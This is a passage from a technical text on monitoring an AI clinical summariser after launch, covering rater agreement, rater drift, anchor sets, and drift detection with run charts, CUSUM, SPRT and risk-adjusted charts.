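Some rounds are scheduled, perhaps once a quarter, and others follow a known event such as a new model, an edited prompt or a new note template. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) compares the monitoring of AI tools with the way hospitals review their own clinicians. In the US, that review has an ongoing part, which applies to everyone at intervals, and a focused part for clinicians who are new or whose work has raised a concern. Scheduled rounds are much like the ongoing part, and rounds that follow an event are much like the focused part.

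A triggered round can measure the effect of a change soon after it happens, but only if the hospital knows about it. A calendar round can catch gradual or unannounced changes, though it may catch them late. If a vendor replaces a model the day after a quarterly round, the new model will write summaries for three months before anyone rates them.

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) provide evidence that an organisation's own records don't capture every change. In their study, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of an AI agent interviewing job applicants between March and August 2026. The company released three updates that affected the agent's behaviour, but quality also changed substantially between them. Possible causes include different applicants, settings that no one logged and changes the vendor made to a model without renaming it. If the company had rated the agent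 only after its own updates, it would have missed some of these changes in quality.

They also estimate how long a set of ratings stays useful. About five weeks after a batch, the uncertainty about the agent's current quality had grown as large as the biggest change they saw around a logged update. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden shifts, and a hospital summariser may change much more slowly. The method is more useful than the number. If a round costs c and takes place every h weeks, rating costs c/h per week. Long intervals have a cost too, since the hospital is acting on old information. In their model this cost averages κqh/2 per week, where q measures how fast quality drifts and κ measures how much harm an outdated estimate does. The total is lowest when

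h = √(2c / κq)

The best interval between rounds halves if quality drifts four times as fast, and doubles if a round costs four times as much. The formula assumes that each round measures quality precisely, which may not be true with a small sample, and few hospitals know how fast their own quality drifts. They could start with frequent rounds and hold them less often if the scores stay steady.

If a sample includes summaries from before and after a model update, the hospital should record which are which. If the update lowers the average rating by 0.4 points and half the sample predates it, the sample's average falls by only 0.2. A hospital that controls when it switches models can make a better comparison by running the new model on saved copies of records from before the update. Raters can then compare old and new summaries of the same patients without knowing which model wrote them. This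 removes differences in case mix, and any change in the raters affects both versions. The comparison can't show how the new model handles records written after the switch.

### How closely raters agree

If two raters often score the same summary differently, a change in the average score is harder to interpret. The common measures of agreement capture different things, so one can be low while another is high for the same ratings.

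The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits scores on a scale. It estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between summaries:

ICC = variation between summaries / (variation between summaries + variation between raters + leftover variation)

A value of 1 means that all the variation comes from the summaries. The formula above measures absolute agreement. Another version measures consistency and leaves out the variation between raters. If one rater gives three summaries 3, 4 and 5 and another gives them 2, 3 and 4, the second is always one point stricter, so the consistency ICC is 1 but the absolute ICC is 0.67.

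The ICC of 0.867 in the PDSQI-9 validation measures consistency. A hospital could get the same figure even if its new panel scored every summary half a point lower. Consistency is enough to tell good summaries from bad ones on a single occasion, but comparing scores over time also requires raters to be equally strict each time.

The validation ICC of 0.867 also describes the average of several raters, which is more reliable than one rater's score. If a single rater's reliability is r, the average of k raters has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). If 0.867 refers to the average of five raters, reliability is about 0.57 for a single rater and 0.72 for the average of two. A hospital with two raters per summary should calculate its own ICC rather than use the published one.

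Cohen's kappa suits yes-or-no ratings, such as whether a summary contains a serious error. It measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement is a problem when nearly all summaries are good. Two raters who each flag 5% of summaries at random will agree 90.5% of the time, because both will pass almost everything. Raters can then beat chance by at most 9.5 percentage points, and a few disagreements remove most of that margin. For yes-or-no ratings, Gwet's coefficient instead estimates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of summaries that the raters flag. When p is 5%, this gives 9.5% instead of 90.5%.

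Three invented sets of 100 summaries show the effect:

| | Errors rare | Errors common | Errors rare, no shared flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters pass the summary | 92 | 47 | 90 |
| Both flag a serious error | 2 | 47 | 0 |
| Only one flags an error | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's coefficient | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

When errors are rare, raters can agree on 94 of 100 summaries and still have a kappa of only 0.37. Gwet's coefficient avoids this problem, and the Groningen researchers chose a version of it for ordered scores because most of their scores were near the top. But a high Gwet's coefficient can be falsely reassuring. In the last column, it is 0.89 even though the raters never flag the same summary. Abou Mrad and colleagues use a similar invented example, in which an AI judge agrees with clinicians on 90% of notes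 but misses every unsafe one. A low kappa may therefore correctly indicate that raters can't agree on which summaries are bad. It is safest to publish the counts along with the team's preferred coefficient.

In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert asked 31 Flemish clinicians to assess the same 30 AI summaries with 94 yes-or-no questions about layout and content. The median kappa between pairs of raters was low, at 0.36, but the ICC was high, at 0.945. They attribute the gap partly to the many layout questions to which almost everyone answered yes. Averaging could be another reason. If the ICC describes the average of all 31 clinicians' ratings, the formula above gives 0.95 for a single-rater reliability of 0.36. With two raters, it gives only about 0.53.

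Raters may also disagree because the instructions are ambiguous. Flemish raters agreed least about medication, partly because the prompt told the model to "show temporary medication" and raters interpreted this differently. A hospital that finds low agreement should read the disputed cases before concluding that the raters are at fault.

### How raters change

Raters who agree with each other may still mark differently than they did a year ago, and the panel may have new members. Zhang and Esposito compared a new reviewer with an existing one on the same batches of AI interviews. The existing reviewer scored every batch, while the new one joined in May and scored roughly half of each batch from then on. The new reviewer's scores were lower by 0.79 standard deviations, a large gap.

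The unadjusted average scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. When adjusted for who did the scoring, they rose by 0.102 standard deviations a month. The agent had improved while the panel became stricter, and the two changes cancelled out in the unadjusted average. The original reviewer's scores alone also showed the improvement, which supports the adjustment.

A single correction for strictness would not have worked for every item. The newcomer was 1.40 standard deviations stricter about delays in the conversation, where reviewers had to judge how long was too long, but only 0.13 stricter about the structure of the interview. The newcomer also flagged critical failures 2.2 percentage points less often. A new doctor on a hospital panel could similarly lower both the average score and the recorded rate of serious errors. The team should therefore check strictness separately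 for each item, which requires old and new raters to score some of the same summaries in every round.

*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed raters who marked the writing paper of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' strictness was not stable, so their past marking was of limited use in predicting how they would mark next time. Panels were steadier when the same raters returned than when many newcomers joined, which is a reason for hospitals to replace raters a few at a time.

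Raters don't always grow more lenient. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, tracked essay markers over five periods and found that their strictness moved towards the group's average. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* looked at three rounds of a school testing programme. Maths scoring stayed fairly stable, short-answer scoring in English became slightly stricter, and essay scoring became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect on a pupil's result was less than one point on scales of more than 400 points. That is reassuring for large testing programmes, where maths questions and many raters limit the effect of any one rater's habits, but those habits would matter much more on a hospital panel of three doctors.

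Hospital raters also gain experience with the tool they are judging. The Groningen raters had never used theirs, because the hospital had switched it on only for the study. By the first round after go-live, a rater may have read hundreds of AI summaries. Some will have learned that the tool gets medication lists wrong, so they check these first and find more errors. Others will have grown used to its style and rate it more leniently. It is hard to predict which effect will be larger.

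Knowing that a summary was written after the launch could also affect its score. A doctor who campaigned for the tool may want it to do well, while one who has just dealt with a bad summary may expect others to be bad. Seeing earlier scores could sway raters too. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. Raters should therefore not see earlier scores or be able to tell whether a summary is old or new.

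### Mixing old summaries into a new round

An anchor set is a fixed group of baseline summaries that raters score again in each round. Because the summaries stay the same, any change in their scores probably comes from the raters. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests US students, uses the same idea. It has current scorers rate a pool of answers from an earlier year and compares the new scores with the old.

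Suppose a hospital's baseline average was 4.3 out of 5. A year later a new panel rates 100 new summaries, and the average is 4.0. The hospital has also mixed in 40 baseline summaries, with nothing to mark them as old. They too averaged 4.3 at baseline, and the new panel gives them 4.0. The estimated change in the tool is the change in the new summaries minus the change in the anchor set:

(4.0 − 4.3) − (4.0 − 4.3) = 0

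The new panel is 0.3 points stricter, and the best estimate is that the quality of the summaries has not changed. If the anchors had stayed at 4.3, the whole decline would have been attributed to the new summaries. If the anchors had fallen to 4.0 while the new summaries stayed at 4.3, the tool would have improved by 0.3 points, but the raw scores would not have shown it.

The correction is itself an estimate. If the gap between old and new scores typically varies by 0.6 points from one anchor to another, the hospital can estimate from 40 anchors that the new panel is about 0.1 to 0.5 points stricter. It can therefore rule out a large decline more easily than a small one. Rating 40 anchors also adds about seven hours of work for each rater, at the pace of the PDSQI-9 validation.

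To keep the anchors hidden, the hospital must remove clues such as the original dates. It can shift every date in a record by the same amount, which preserves the gaps between events. Deschepper and colleagues shifted dates to protect patients' privacy, and a senior physician checked that the treatment still made sense for its time. Raters also need the frozen record so that they see the same chart the baseline panel saw.

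The choice of anchors can make raters seem to have changed their standards when they haven't. A team might want equal numbers of good and poor summaries so that raters see the full range. Suppose a rater passed 180 summaries in the baseline and failed 20. Raters are never perfectly consistent, so on a second reading 8 of the 20 failures pass and 8 of the 180 passes fail. The overall pass rate stays at 90%. But an anchor set with 20 of each would gain 8 passes and lose about one, so its pass rate would rise from 50% to about 68% and the rater would look much more lenient.

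Using simulated exam scores, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) found in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that a standard test raised far too many false alarms when equal numbers were rescored from each score level, but that false alarms stayed at an acceptable level when the numbers matched the original spread of scores. The simplest solution for a hospital is to draw the anchors at random from the baseline. If it needs more poor summaries, it can weight the results. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) found in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that weighting gives the correct average, although the usual significance tests may still be unreliable. The hospital could also have two people score each summary at baseline, choose anchors by one score and compare the new panel's scores with the other.

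NCES, the US agency that runs NAEP, decides how much disagreement with old scores is acceptable by looking at how well the original scorers agreed among themselves. For questions with four to six score levels, exact agreement between years should be within 10 percentage points of the earlier figure. If two baseline raters gave the same mark 70% of the time, a new panel should match the old marks at least 60% of the time. A worse result leads to an investigation. NCES set these limits for its own tests, so they are at best a starting point for a hospital. The hospital must also check whether the new marks are higher or lower than the old ones.

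An anchor set can show that raters have changed, but not which panel was right. If both panels overlook the same omission, their anchor scores will still match. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes a common accuracy check, in which testing programmes slip answers with expert scores into the raters' normal work. Raters whose scores differ too much from the experts' may need retraining, or someone else may have to rescore their cases. A hospital could do this with a few summaries whose errors a careful group of specialists has already listed.

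The old summaries in the anchor set also reflect the patients the hospital was treating when they were written. If the hospital has since opened a transplant unit, an anchor set without transplant cases can't show how strictly the panel rates summaries of those cases. If a new model writes in a different style, raters may recognise the anchors even if the hospital hides the dates. Returning raters may also remember some of them. The team can add a few summaries from each round to the anchor set and retire the oldest gradually, so that successive sets always overlap.

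Medical standards can change too. If a new guideline makes a certain kidney test important for patients on a common drug, raters will mark down an old summary that leaves the test out, even though it was complete by the standards of its time. The anchor scores will fall, and the usual correction for stricter rating would add the points back to the new summaries. But if the new summaries also leave out the test, they deserve the lower scores because they no longer meet clinicians' needs.

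## Descriptive signals and formal drift detection

A descriptive signal is an observed difference in scores, reported without a rule that controls how often chance alone would produce it. Formal drift detection raises an alarm using a statistical rule with a known false-alarm rate and a known chance of catching a specified change. A hospital can use the same ratings for both, but formal detection requires it to set the rule before seeing them.

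*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines "statistically valid" methods as those that give explicit guarantees on error rates under assumptions stated beforehand. The paper covers tools that predict a diagnosis or a risk and excludes language models, but the definition applies equally well to ratings of summaries. Few tools of any kind are monitored to this standard. The paper cites a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, had a plan for surveillance after launch.

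### A year of monthly ratings

Suppose a hospital's baseline of 100 summaries averaged 4.30 out of 5, and scores typically vary by 0.6 points between summaries. After go-live, clinicians rate 20 random summaries a month.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 4.35 | 4.22 | 4.41 | 4.28 | 4.33 | 4.19 | 4.26 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 4.24 | 4.15 |

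The ratings averaged 4.30 in the first half of the year and 4.18 in the second. The tenth month was the lowest, and the last seven months were all below the baseline. A reader may describe the ratings this way, and add that they look worrying, whatever the cause.

These ratings don't show whether the summariser has drifted or stayed stable. The mean of 20 ratings has a typical error of 0.6/√20, or about 0.13, so monthly means could range from about 4.0 to 4.6 even if the tool's true average stayed at 4.30. A real loss of 0.1 or 0.2 points would produce similar ratings.

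Choosing a rule after seeing the seven low months would not help, because the choice would determine whether the hospital finds drift. A rule that required seven low months in a row would find it, but a rule that required eight would not. Before the first month, the hospital has to decide which score to follow, how many summaries to sample and how to draw them, the baseline value, the smallest change it wants to catch, the rule for an alarm and how often to apply that rule. If the mix of patients may change, it also has to decide how to allow for that.

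Claims of "drift" and "no drift" need different tests. Dolin and colleagues start from the assumption that performance has fallen by no more than an acceptable amount, τ, and raise an alarm only if the data contradict this:

assumption: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ  alarm: M₀ − M₁ > τ

Here M₀ is performance before go-live and M₁ is performance afterwards. If there is no alarm, the hospital has not rejected the assumption of no drift, but it has not proved it either. To claim that quality has held up, it must start by assuming that the loss is too large, then reject that assumption using a non-inferiority margin. If it had planned from the start to pool the ratings from each half-year, the second half would give a change of −0.12 with a 95% interval from about −0.28 to +0.03. That rules out a loss of 0.3 but not one of 0.2. No sample can show that the change is exactly zero, so a finding of "no drift" can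 only mean no drift larger than the margin.

### Why testing every month raises false alarms

The obvious way to make the monthly ratings formal is to run a significance test each month. A test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n months is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 46% after a year and 71% after two. Testing each of the nine PDSQI-9 items every month makes 108 tests a year, of which about five would be significant by chance. Adding separate tests for each ward multiplies the number again.

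Monthly comparisons with the same baseline aren't fully independent. If the baseline sample happened to contain unusually good summaries, every later month will tend to look worse. False alarms can therefore come in clusters, which are more convincing than isolated ones because the alarms seem to confirm each other.

A hospital can divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among the tests it plans. With twelve monthly tests, each would use a significance threshold of 0.05/12, or about 0.4%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year to 5% at most, but makes each test much less likely to detect a real decline. Each test also ignores earlier months, even though seven slightly low months in a row are better evidence of a decline than one. The methods below use results from earlier months in different ways.

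### Run charts and control charts

A run chart is the simplest of these methods. The hospital plots its monthly scores in order, draws a line at the baseline median, and counts how many points in a row fall on the same side. If the tool hasn't changed and the line is in the right place, each point is like the toss of a coin. The average number of points before the first run of r on either side is then

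2ʳ − 1

With r = 8, the hospital would wait on average 255 months, or about 21 years, for a false alarm, and with r = 6 just over five years. The invented series has seven low months in a row by month 12, so the eight-point rule would raise an alarm only if month 13 were also low.

A point's distance from the line doesn't affect how the chart counts it, so a disastrous month counts the same as a slightly poor one. The chart also depends on an accurate baseline. The average of 100 ratings has a typical error of 0.06 points. If the line is 0.06 too high, about two-thirds of the points will fall below it even though the tool is unchanged, and the average wait for a false alarm drops from 255 months to about 70.

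Control charts add limits based on how much the scores should vary. Walter Shewhart introduced them in manufacturing in the 1920s. For a monthly mean, the usual limits are

μ₀ ± 3σ/√n

where μ₀ is the baseline mean, σ is the typical variation between summaries and n is the number rated each month. Here they are 4.30 ± 0.40, so only a month below 3.90 or above 4.70 raises an alarm. None of the twelve does.

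Two averages describe how such a chart behaves. The first is the number of points before an alarm when nothing has changed, the usual way to express a false-alarm rate. The second is the detection delay, the number of points between a real change and the alarm. According to *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010), a standard chart with these limits gives one false alarm per 370 points, or nearly 31 years of monthly ratings. Limits that keep false alarms this rare also slow detection. If the true average rating fell by 0.3 points, the chart would take four or five months on average to raise an alarm. If it fell by 0.12, as it may have done here, the alarm would take almost five years.

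The version for yes-or-no results is called a p-chart. Here a summary "fails" if it contains at least one serious error, and p is the baseline failure rate:

p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

With a baseline failure rate of 10% and 20 ratings a month, the upper limit is 30.1%, so an alarm requires seven failures in one month. The lower limit is below zero, so even a month with no failures can't count as an improvement.

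*Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) adds two rules to the p-chart. The chart also raises an alarm when two out of three consecutive points fall beyond narrower limits (calculated with 2 instead of 3 in the formula), or when eight points in a row fall on the same side of the baseline. Extra rules shorten the detection delay but cause more false alarms, so a hospital should recalculate the false-alarm rate whenever it adds a rule.

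The control limits are only as reliable as the baseline data used to set them. Woodall, a statistician who reviewed the use of control charts in health care, separates ongoing monitoring from the earlier analysis of past data, which checks that the process was stable and estimates its normal level. If a hospital changes its prompt halfway through collecting the baseline, the data mix two versions of the tool, and neither the mean nor the limits will describe the version it launched.

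### The CUSUM chart

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total of the evidence that the failure rate has risen. The hospital chooses an acceptable rate, p₀, and a rate it wants to detect, p₁. After each rating it updates the total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

- if the summary fails, wₜ = ln(p₁/p₀)
- if it passes, wₜ = ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

Each weight compares how likely a result is at the two failure rates. If the hospital wants to detect a rise from 10% to 20%, a failure adds ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.693 to the total because it is twice as likely at 20%. A pass adds ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118 because it is slightly less likely at 20%. The total therefore tends to fall when 10% of summaries fail and to rise when 20% do.

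If the first three ratings are pass, pass, fail, the total is 0, 0 and then 0.693. Three more passes lower it to 0.340. Two failures then raise it to 1.726, a pass lowers it to 1.608, and another failure raises it to 2.301. The total never falls below zero because a long run of passes would otherwise make it negative, and if the tool then got worse, failures would have to bring the total back up to zero before anyone noticed.

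The hospital also needs a threshold for the alarm. A failure moves the total about six times as far as a pass, so clinicians can keep the arithmetic in whole numbers by adding 6 points for each failure and subtracting 1 for each pass. They can then raise an alarm at 26 points, which is about 3.06 on the original scale. Five failures in a row would reach that threshold, as would a longer stretch with a few too many failures.

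The average waiting times for this chart can be calculated exactly. At a steady failure rate of 10%, the chart gives a false alarm after 556 ratings on average, or about 28 months at 20 ratings a month. If the rate has risen to 20% and the total starts from zero, the alarm comes after 51 ratings on average, or two and a half months. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) reports similar results from simulations of a CUSUM designed for the same rise and set to give a false alarm every 500 to 600 observations. The average delay was 44 observations, a little shorter because the total is often above zero when the change happens. The standard deviation was 35, so a hospital could easily wait one month or four.

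This chart averages 28 months between false alarms, but it has roughly a one-in-three chance of a false alarm within its first year. Neuburger and colleagues point out that more than half of false alarms come before the average. The software described in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) therefore lets users choose a threshold by the chance of a false alarm over a set period, such as 5% in one year. For the summariser, meeting that 5% limit would mean raising the threshold from 26 points to 44, which would increase the average delay to about 95 ratings, or nearly five months.

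The table compares these settings with p-charts that use different limits. It assumes 20 ratings a month and, for the p-charts, a change at the start of a month.

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a rise from 10% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more failures in a month (the usual limit) | 35 years | 11.5 months |
| 6 or more failures in a month | 7.4 years | 5.1 months |
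| 5 or more failures in a month | 23 months | 2.7 months |
| CUSUM, alarm at 26 points | 28 months | 2.5 months |
| CUSUM, alarm at 44 points | 20 years | 4.8 months |

If the hospital can tolerate a false alarm about every two years, counting failures each month works almost as well as a CUSUM and is easier to explain. The CUSUM is clearly better when false alarms have to be rare. With a threshold of 44 points, it detects drift slightly faster than the six-failure rule and gives false alarms less than half as often.

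Studies that compare these charts usually favour the CUSUM for small changes. Neuburger and colleagues set their charts to give no more than about one false alarm per 10,000 patients. When a 1% event rate rose by two percentage points, the p-chart took 600 patients to detect it and the CUSUM took 320. They also plotted deaths after bowel cancer surgery at a hospital that did about 30 operations a month. The CUSUM raised an alarm in month 9 and the p-chart in month 13. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* simulated how often doctors ordered unnecessary bone scans. The p-chart took 23 quarters on average to raise an alarm, and two forms of CUSUM took about 7.

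An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart was faster still in that study, at 5.5 quarters. It plots Zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁, where xₜ is the latest result and λ sets how quickly older results lose influence. Unlike a CUSUM total, the plotted value is an estimate of the current failure rate, so clinicians can read it directly.

All these figures assume that the hospital knows its baseline rate. Ross and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong baseline by setting a CUSUM to detect a rise from 20% to 30% when the true rate was rising from 10% to 20%. The average delay went from 44 observations to 497, or from about two months to two years at 20 ratings a month. A hospital could easily make this mistake, because 5 failures in 50 baseline summaries are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%.

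One proposed method needs no baseline rate. After every observation, it splits the series at each possible point, compares the failure rates before and after the split, and selects the split with the strongest evidence of a rise. Its threshold accounts for all these comparisons to control false alarms. When the failure rate rose from 10% to 20% after 300 observations, the average delay in detection was 56 observations, not much worse than the 44 for a perfectly set CUSUM. When the rise came after only 50 observations, the delay was 163. This hospital would take two and a half months to collect 50 observations, so the method would be slow to detect any change soon after launch.

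A CUSUM is also slow to detect changes smaller than the one it was set for. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, set one to detect a doubling of the odds of death, which would raise the death rate from 10% to about 18%, with a false alarm roughly every 1,300 patients. When the simulated death rate rose to 12.5%, only 12% of the charts were above their threshold 100 patients later.

### The sequential probability ratio test

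The sequential probability ratio test uses the same weights as the CUSUM but can end in either of two conclusions. It adds them up without a floor at zero:

Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + wₜ

The hospital chooses α, the acceptable chance of concluding that the rate is 20% when it is 10%, and β, the acceptable chance of the opposite mistake. It then continues to rate summaries until the total crosses one of two boundaries:

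- conclude that the higher rate fits better if Lₜ ≥ ln((1 − β)/α)
- conclude that the lower rate fits better if Lₜ ≤ ln(β/(1 − α))

With α at 5% and β at 20%, the boundaries are 2.77 and −1.56. These error rates are common. *The learning curve for minimally invasive Oxford phase 3 unicompartmental knee arthroplasty* uses them to judge knee operations, with 20% as the acceptable failure rate and 40% as the unacceptable one. For the summariser, fourteen passes in a row from the start would end the test in favour of the 10% failure rate. On average, the test would take roughly 37 ratings if the true rate is 10% and 43 if it is 20%, compared with about 70 for a fixed-sample test with the same error rates.

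The test suits a one-time question, such as whether a new model is safe to keep after an update. Raters can start the day after the switch and stop as soon as the answer is clear. But an answer of "10%" only means that 10% fits the ratings better than 20%, and the test may well give the same answer if the true rate is 14%. It also doesn't cover the months after it stops. To keep monitoring, the hospital would have to reset the total to zero each time it reaches the lower boundary, which is close to what a CUSUM does with its floor.

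The test takes more planning than the charts because the hospital must decide in advance on both rates, the acceptable chance of each kind of error, and the order in which raters take the cases. It also needs ratings to arrive one at a time. If raters return 20 scores at once at the end of the month, the total may jump well past a boundary, and much of the saving is lost.

### When harder cases look like drift

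As long stays become more common, the overall failure rate rises even if the tool is unchanged, which can set off a CUSUM. Suppose the summariser fails on 5% of short stays and 25% of long ones, and three-quarters of patients have short stays, so the overall failure rate is 10%. If a nearby hospital then closes its geriatric ward and long stays grow to half of the total, the overall rate rises to 15%. The CUSUM with its alarm at 26 points would go off after about 113 ratings on average, which would take less than six months.

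This problem first arose in surgery. Surgeons who operate on the sickest patients will have more deaths, and a plain CUSUM chart can signal poor performance when the cause is case mix. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* credits Steiner and colleagues with the first control chart that adjusts for each patient's preoperative risk. Heart surgery data became a standard example, including the 6,994 operations at one UK centre between 1992 and 1998 that *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance* describes.

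In the adjusted chart, each case has its own expected failure probability, pₜ. The chart looks for a rise in the odds, p/(1 − p), by a factor of R:

- if case t fails, wₜ = ln(R/(1 − pₜ + Rpₜ))
- if it passes, wₜ = ln(1/(1 − pₜ + Rpₜ))

A rise from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds by 2.25. With R = 2.25, the weights for the two kinds of stay are:

| Case | Expected failure rate | If it passes | If it fails |
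|---|---|---|---|
| Short stay | 5% | −0.061 | +0.750 |
| Long stay | 25% | −0.272 | +0.539 |

A failure on an easy case raises the total more than a failure on a hard one, and a good summary of a hard case lowers it more than a good summary of an easy one. If the hospital gets more long stays and the tool summarises them as well as before, the total will tend to fall back towards zero. The hospital may still need to recalculate the threshold. Neuburger and colleagues cite simulations in which adjusted charts gave more false alarms than planned when used to monitor high-risk patients.

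Risk adjustment needs a risk model, and hospitals have much better ones for surgery than for summaries. In *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024) built separate models for seven surgical specialties from age, other illnesses, type of anaesthesia and many other factors. Their main dataset covered 10,974 operations, about one in five of which were followed by major complications. A baseline of 100 summaries with ten failures can support separate expected failure rates for two or three groups at most, and even those rates will be rough.

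The hospital must also be careful about what it adjusts for. A surgeon doesn't affect how sick patients are before an operation, but the summariser may partly affect the length of the notes if doctors paste its text into them. Adjusting for note length would then discount failures that the tool helped to cause. Length of stay and age are safer, as is the reason for admission if it comes from the admission record and not from the summary.

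### From an alarm to its cause

An alarm on a chart shows that the ratings no longer fit the baseline, at the stated risk of error. It doesn't show whether the tool, the patients or the raters changed, and by design some alarms will be due to chance.

The chart helps date the change. Cordier and colleagues trace each alarm back to the last time the CUSUM total was at zero and treat the cases since then as the abnormal stretch. If the total was last at zero on 3 March and the vendor installed a new model on 5 March, the update is the first thing to suspect. But the total may have reached zero by chance after the real change, or left zero by chance before it, and something else that happened in the hospital that week could have caused the alarm. To test whether the update was responsible, the hospital can run old records through both models and check the raters with an anchor set. If an AI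 judge did some of the scoring, the judge may also have changed.

Mohammed (2008), in *Plotting basic control charts*, advises teams to plan, before they draw the chart, how they will investigate unusual points. He separates chance variation, which is part of any stable process, from variation with a cause that someone can find. The two need different responses. If the failure rate for summaries has been stable at 10% and that is too high, the team has to improve the tool as a whole, and investigating the worst month will probably be a waste of time.

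### Monitoring the notes that go in

Clinicians can rate perhaps 20 summaries a month, but software can measure every record the tool receives. It can track note length, the number of documents per patient, the share of records with no medication list and how often retrieval fails. With hundreds of records a day, a change in any of these may show up within days.

Researchers have tested formal drift detection mainly on medical images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), a CUSUM chart that tracked batches of about 100 images a day consistently detected artificial changes after a few days. It also raised some false alarms, which the researchers attributed to the wide age range of the children X-rayed. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a similar use of CUSUM on recordings for COVID-19 detection,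 which tracked a statistical measure of how much recent data differed from older data.

None of these signals measures the quality of a summary. Notes might double in length after a template change without the summaries getting worse. The vendor might also install a model that leaves out more diagnoses, and no measure of the notes would detect it because the notes would be the same as before. For this reason, Dolin and colleagues test first whether the data have shifted and then, separately, whether performance has fallen. Running the second test only when the first finds a shift would miss the problem with the vendor's new model, so physicians have to keep rating summaries even when the notes look normal.

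A change in the inputs is a good reason to check performance sooner. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) describes a system for deciding when to audit performance, based on departures from the normal range of a drift measure. That range was established at one medical centre, and the system was tried on data from the COVID-19 pandemic. A hospital could bring forward its next re-rating round if the average record grew by a third in a week.

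Hospitals can also monitor the model with a fixed set of questions. Harada (2026), in *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models*, borrows the idea from laboratories, which run samples of known content to check their machines. He asked ChatGPT 5.4 which was harder in each of 190 pairs of things, such as steel, marshmallow, justice and death, as if they were all solid materials. The model gave the same answer for all 64 pairs that he repeated. When he changed the broader framing of the question, 3 of 36 answers reversed. The study took place in a single session, so it sets a baseline but doesn't show that the method can detect a later change. If the answers later changed, a hospital would have reason to think the vendor had altered the model, but it would still have to read some summaries to find out whether they had got worse.

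### The case for descriptive monitoring

Formal detection takes planning, a sound baseline and someone who understands the statistics. Many hospitals have none of these available. A review that Neuburger and colleagues cite found that only 6% of 1,488 charts used by 30 English hospital boards had limits to show the role of chance. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found that direct evidence on monitoring clinical AI in live use is still limited, so hospitals also have little experience to copy.

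Descriptive monitoring takes little clinician time. At the pace of junior physicians in the PDSQI-9 validation, one clinician can rate 20 summaries in under four hours. The results are also easier to discuss. Cordier and colleagues recommend a plot of observed minus expected failures because surgeons can read it without training. If a hospital expected 24 failures in 240 ratings and found 31, the line is at +7. The plot has no valid alarm rule of its own, and a period with fewer failures than expected can hide a later period with more, so Cordier and colleagues mark the periods flagged by a CUSUM running in the background.

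Reading summaries also reveals errors that no chart was designed to count. Suppose a new model starts to list a relative's illness as the patient's own. A rater would probably mark such a summary down for accuracy, but the failure rate might rise only from 10% to 11%, a change far too small for any of the charts above to detect quickly. A clinician who sees the error twice in one afternoon, however, will recognise the pattern and can search for more cases.

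A single serious error can justify a review without a statistical test. If a summary leaves out a severe penicillin allergy and a doctor prescribes penicillin, the hospital has to find out why the summary omitted it, whatever the average score was that month. Abou Mrad and colleagues list both a report of serious harm and a threshold crossing as reasons for review. A statistical test can be used to check whether such errors have become more common, but the hospital may be able to tell from a single case whether the error could happen again by tracing which notes the model received.

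A descriptive signal can also lead to a formal test, as long as the test uses new data. The hospital with seven low months could decide to test for a fall of 0.2 points, calculate how many ratings that requires, set its rule and start counting from month 13. It should leave the seven low months out of the test because they prompted it.

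## What a small sample can and cannot show

The hospital with seven low months would need about 240 new ratings, or a year's worth at 20 a month, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.2 points. Few evaluations of AI summaries are that large. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* reviewed 30 papers. People assessed 2 to 50 documents in ten of them, 50 to 100 in six, and more than 100 in only two.

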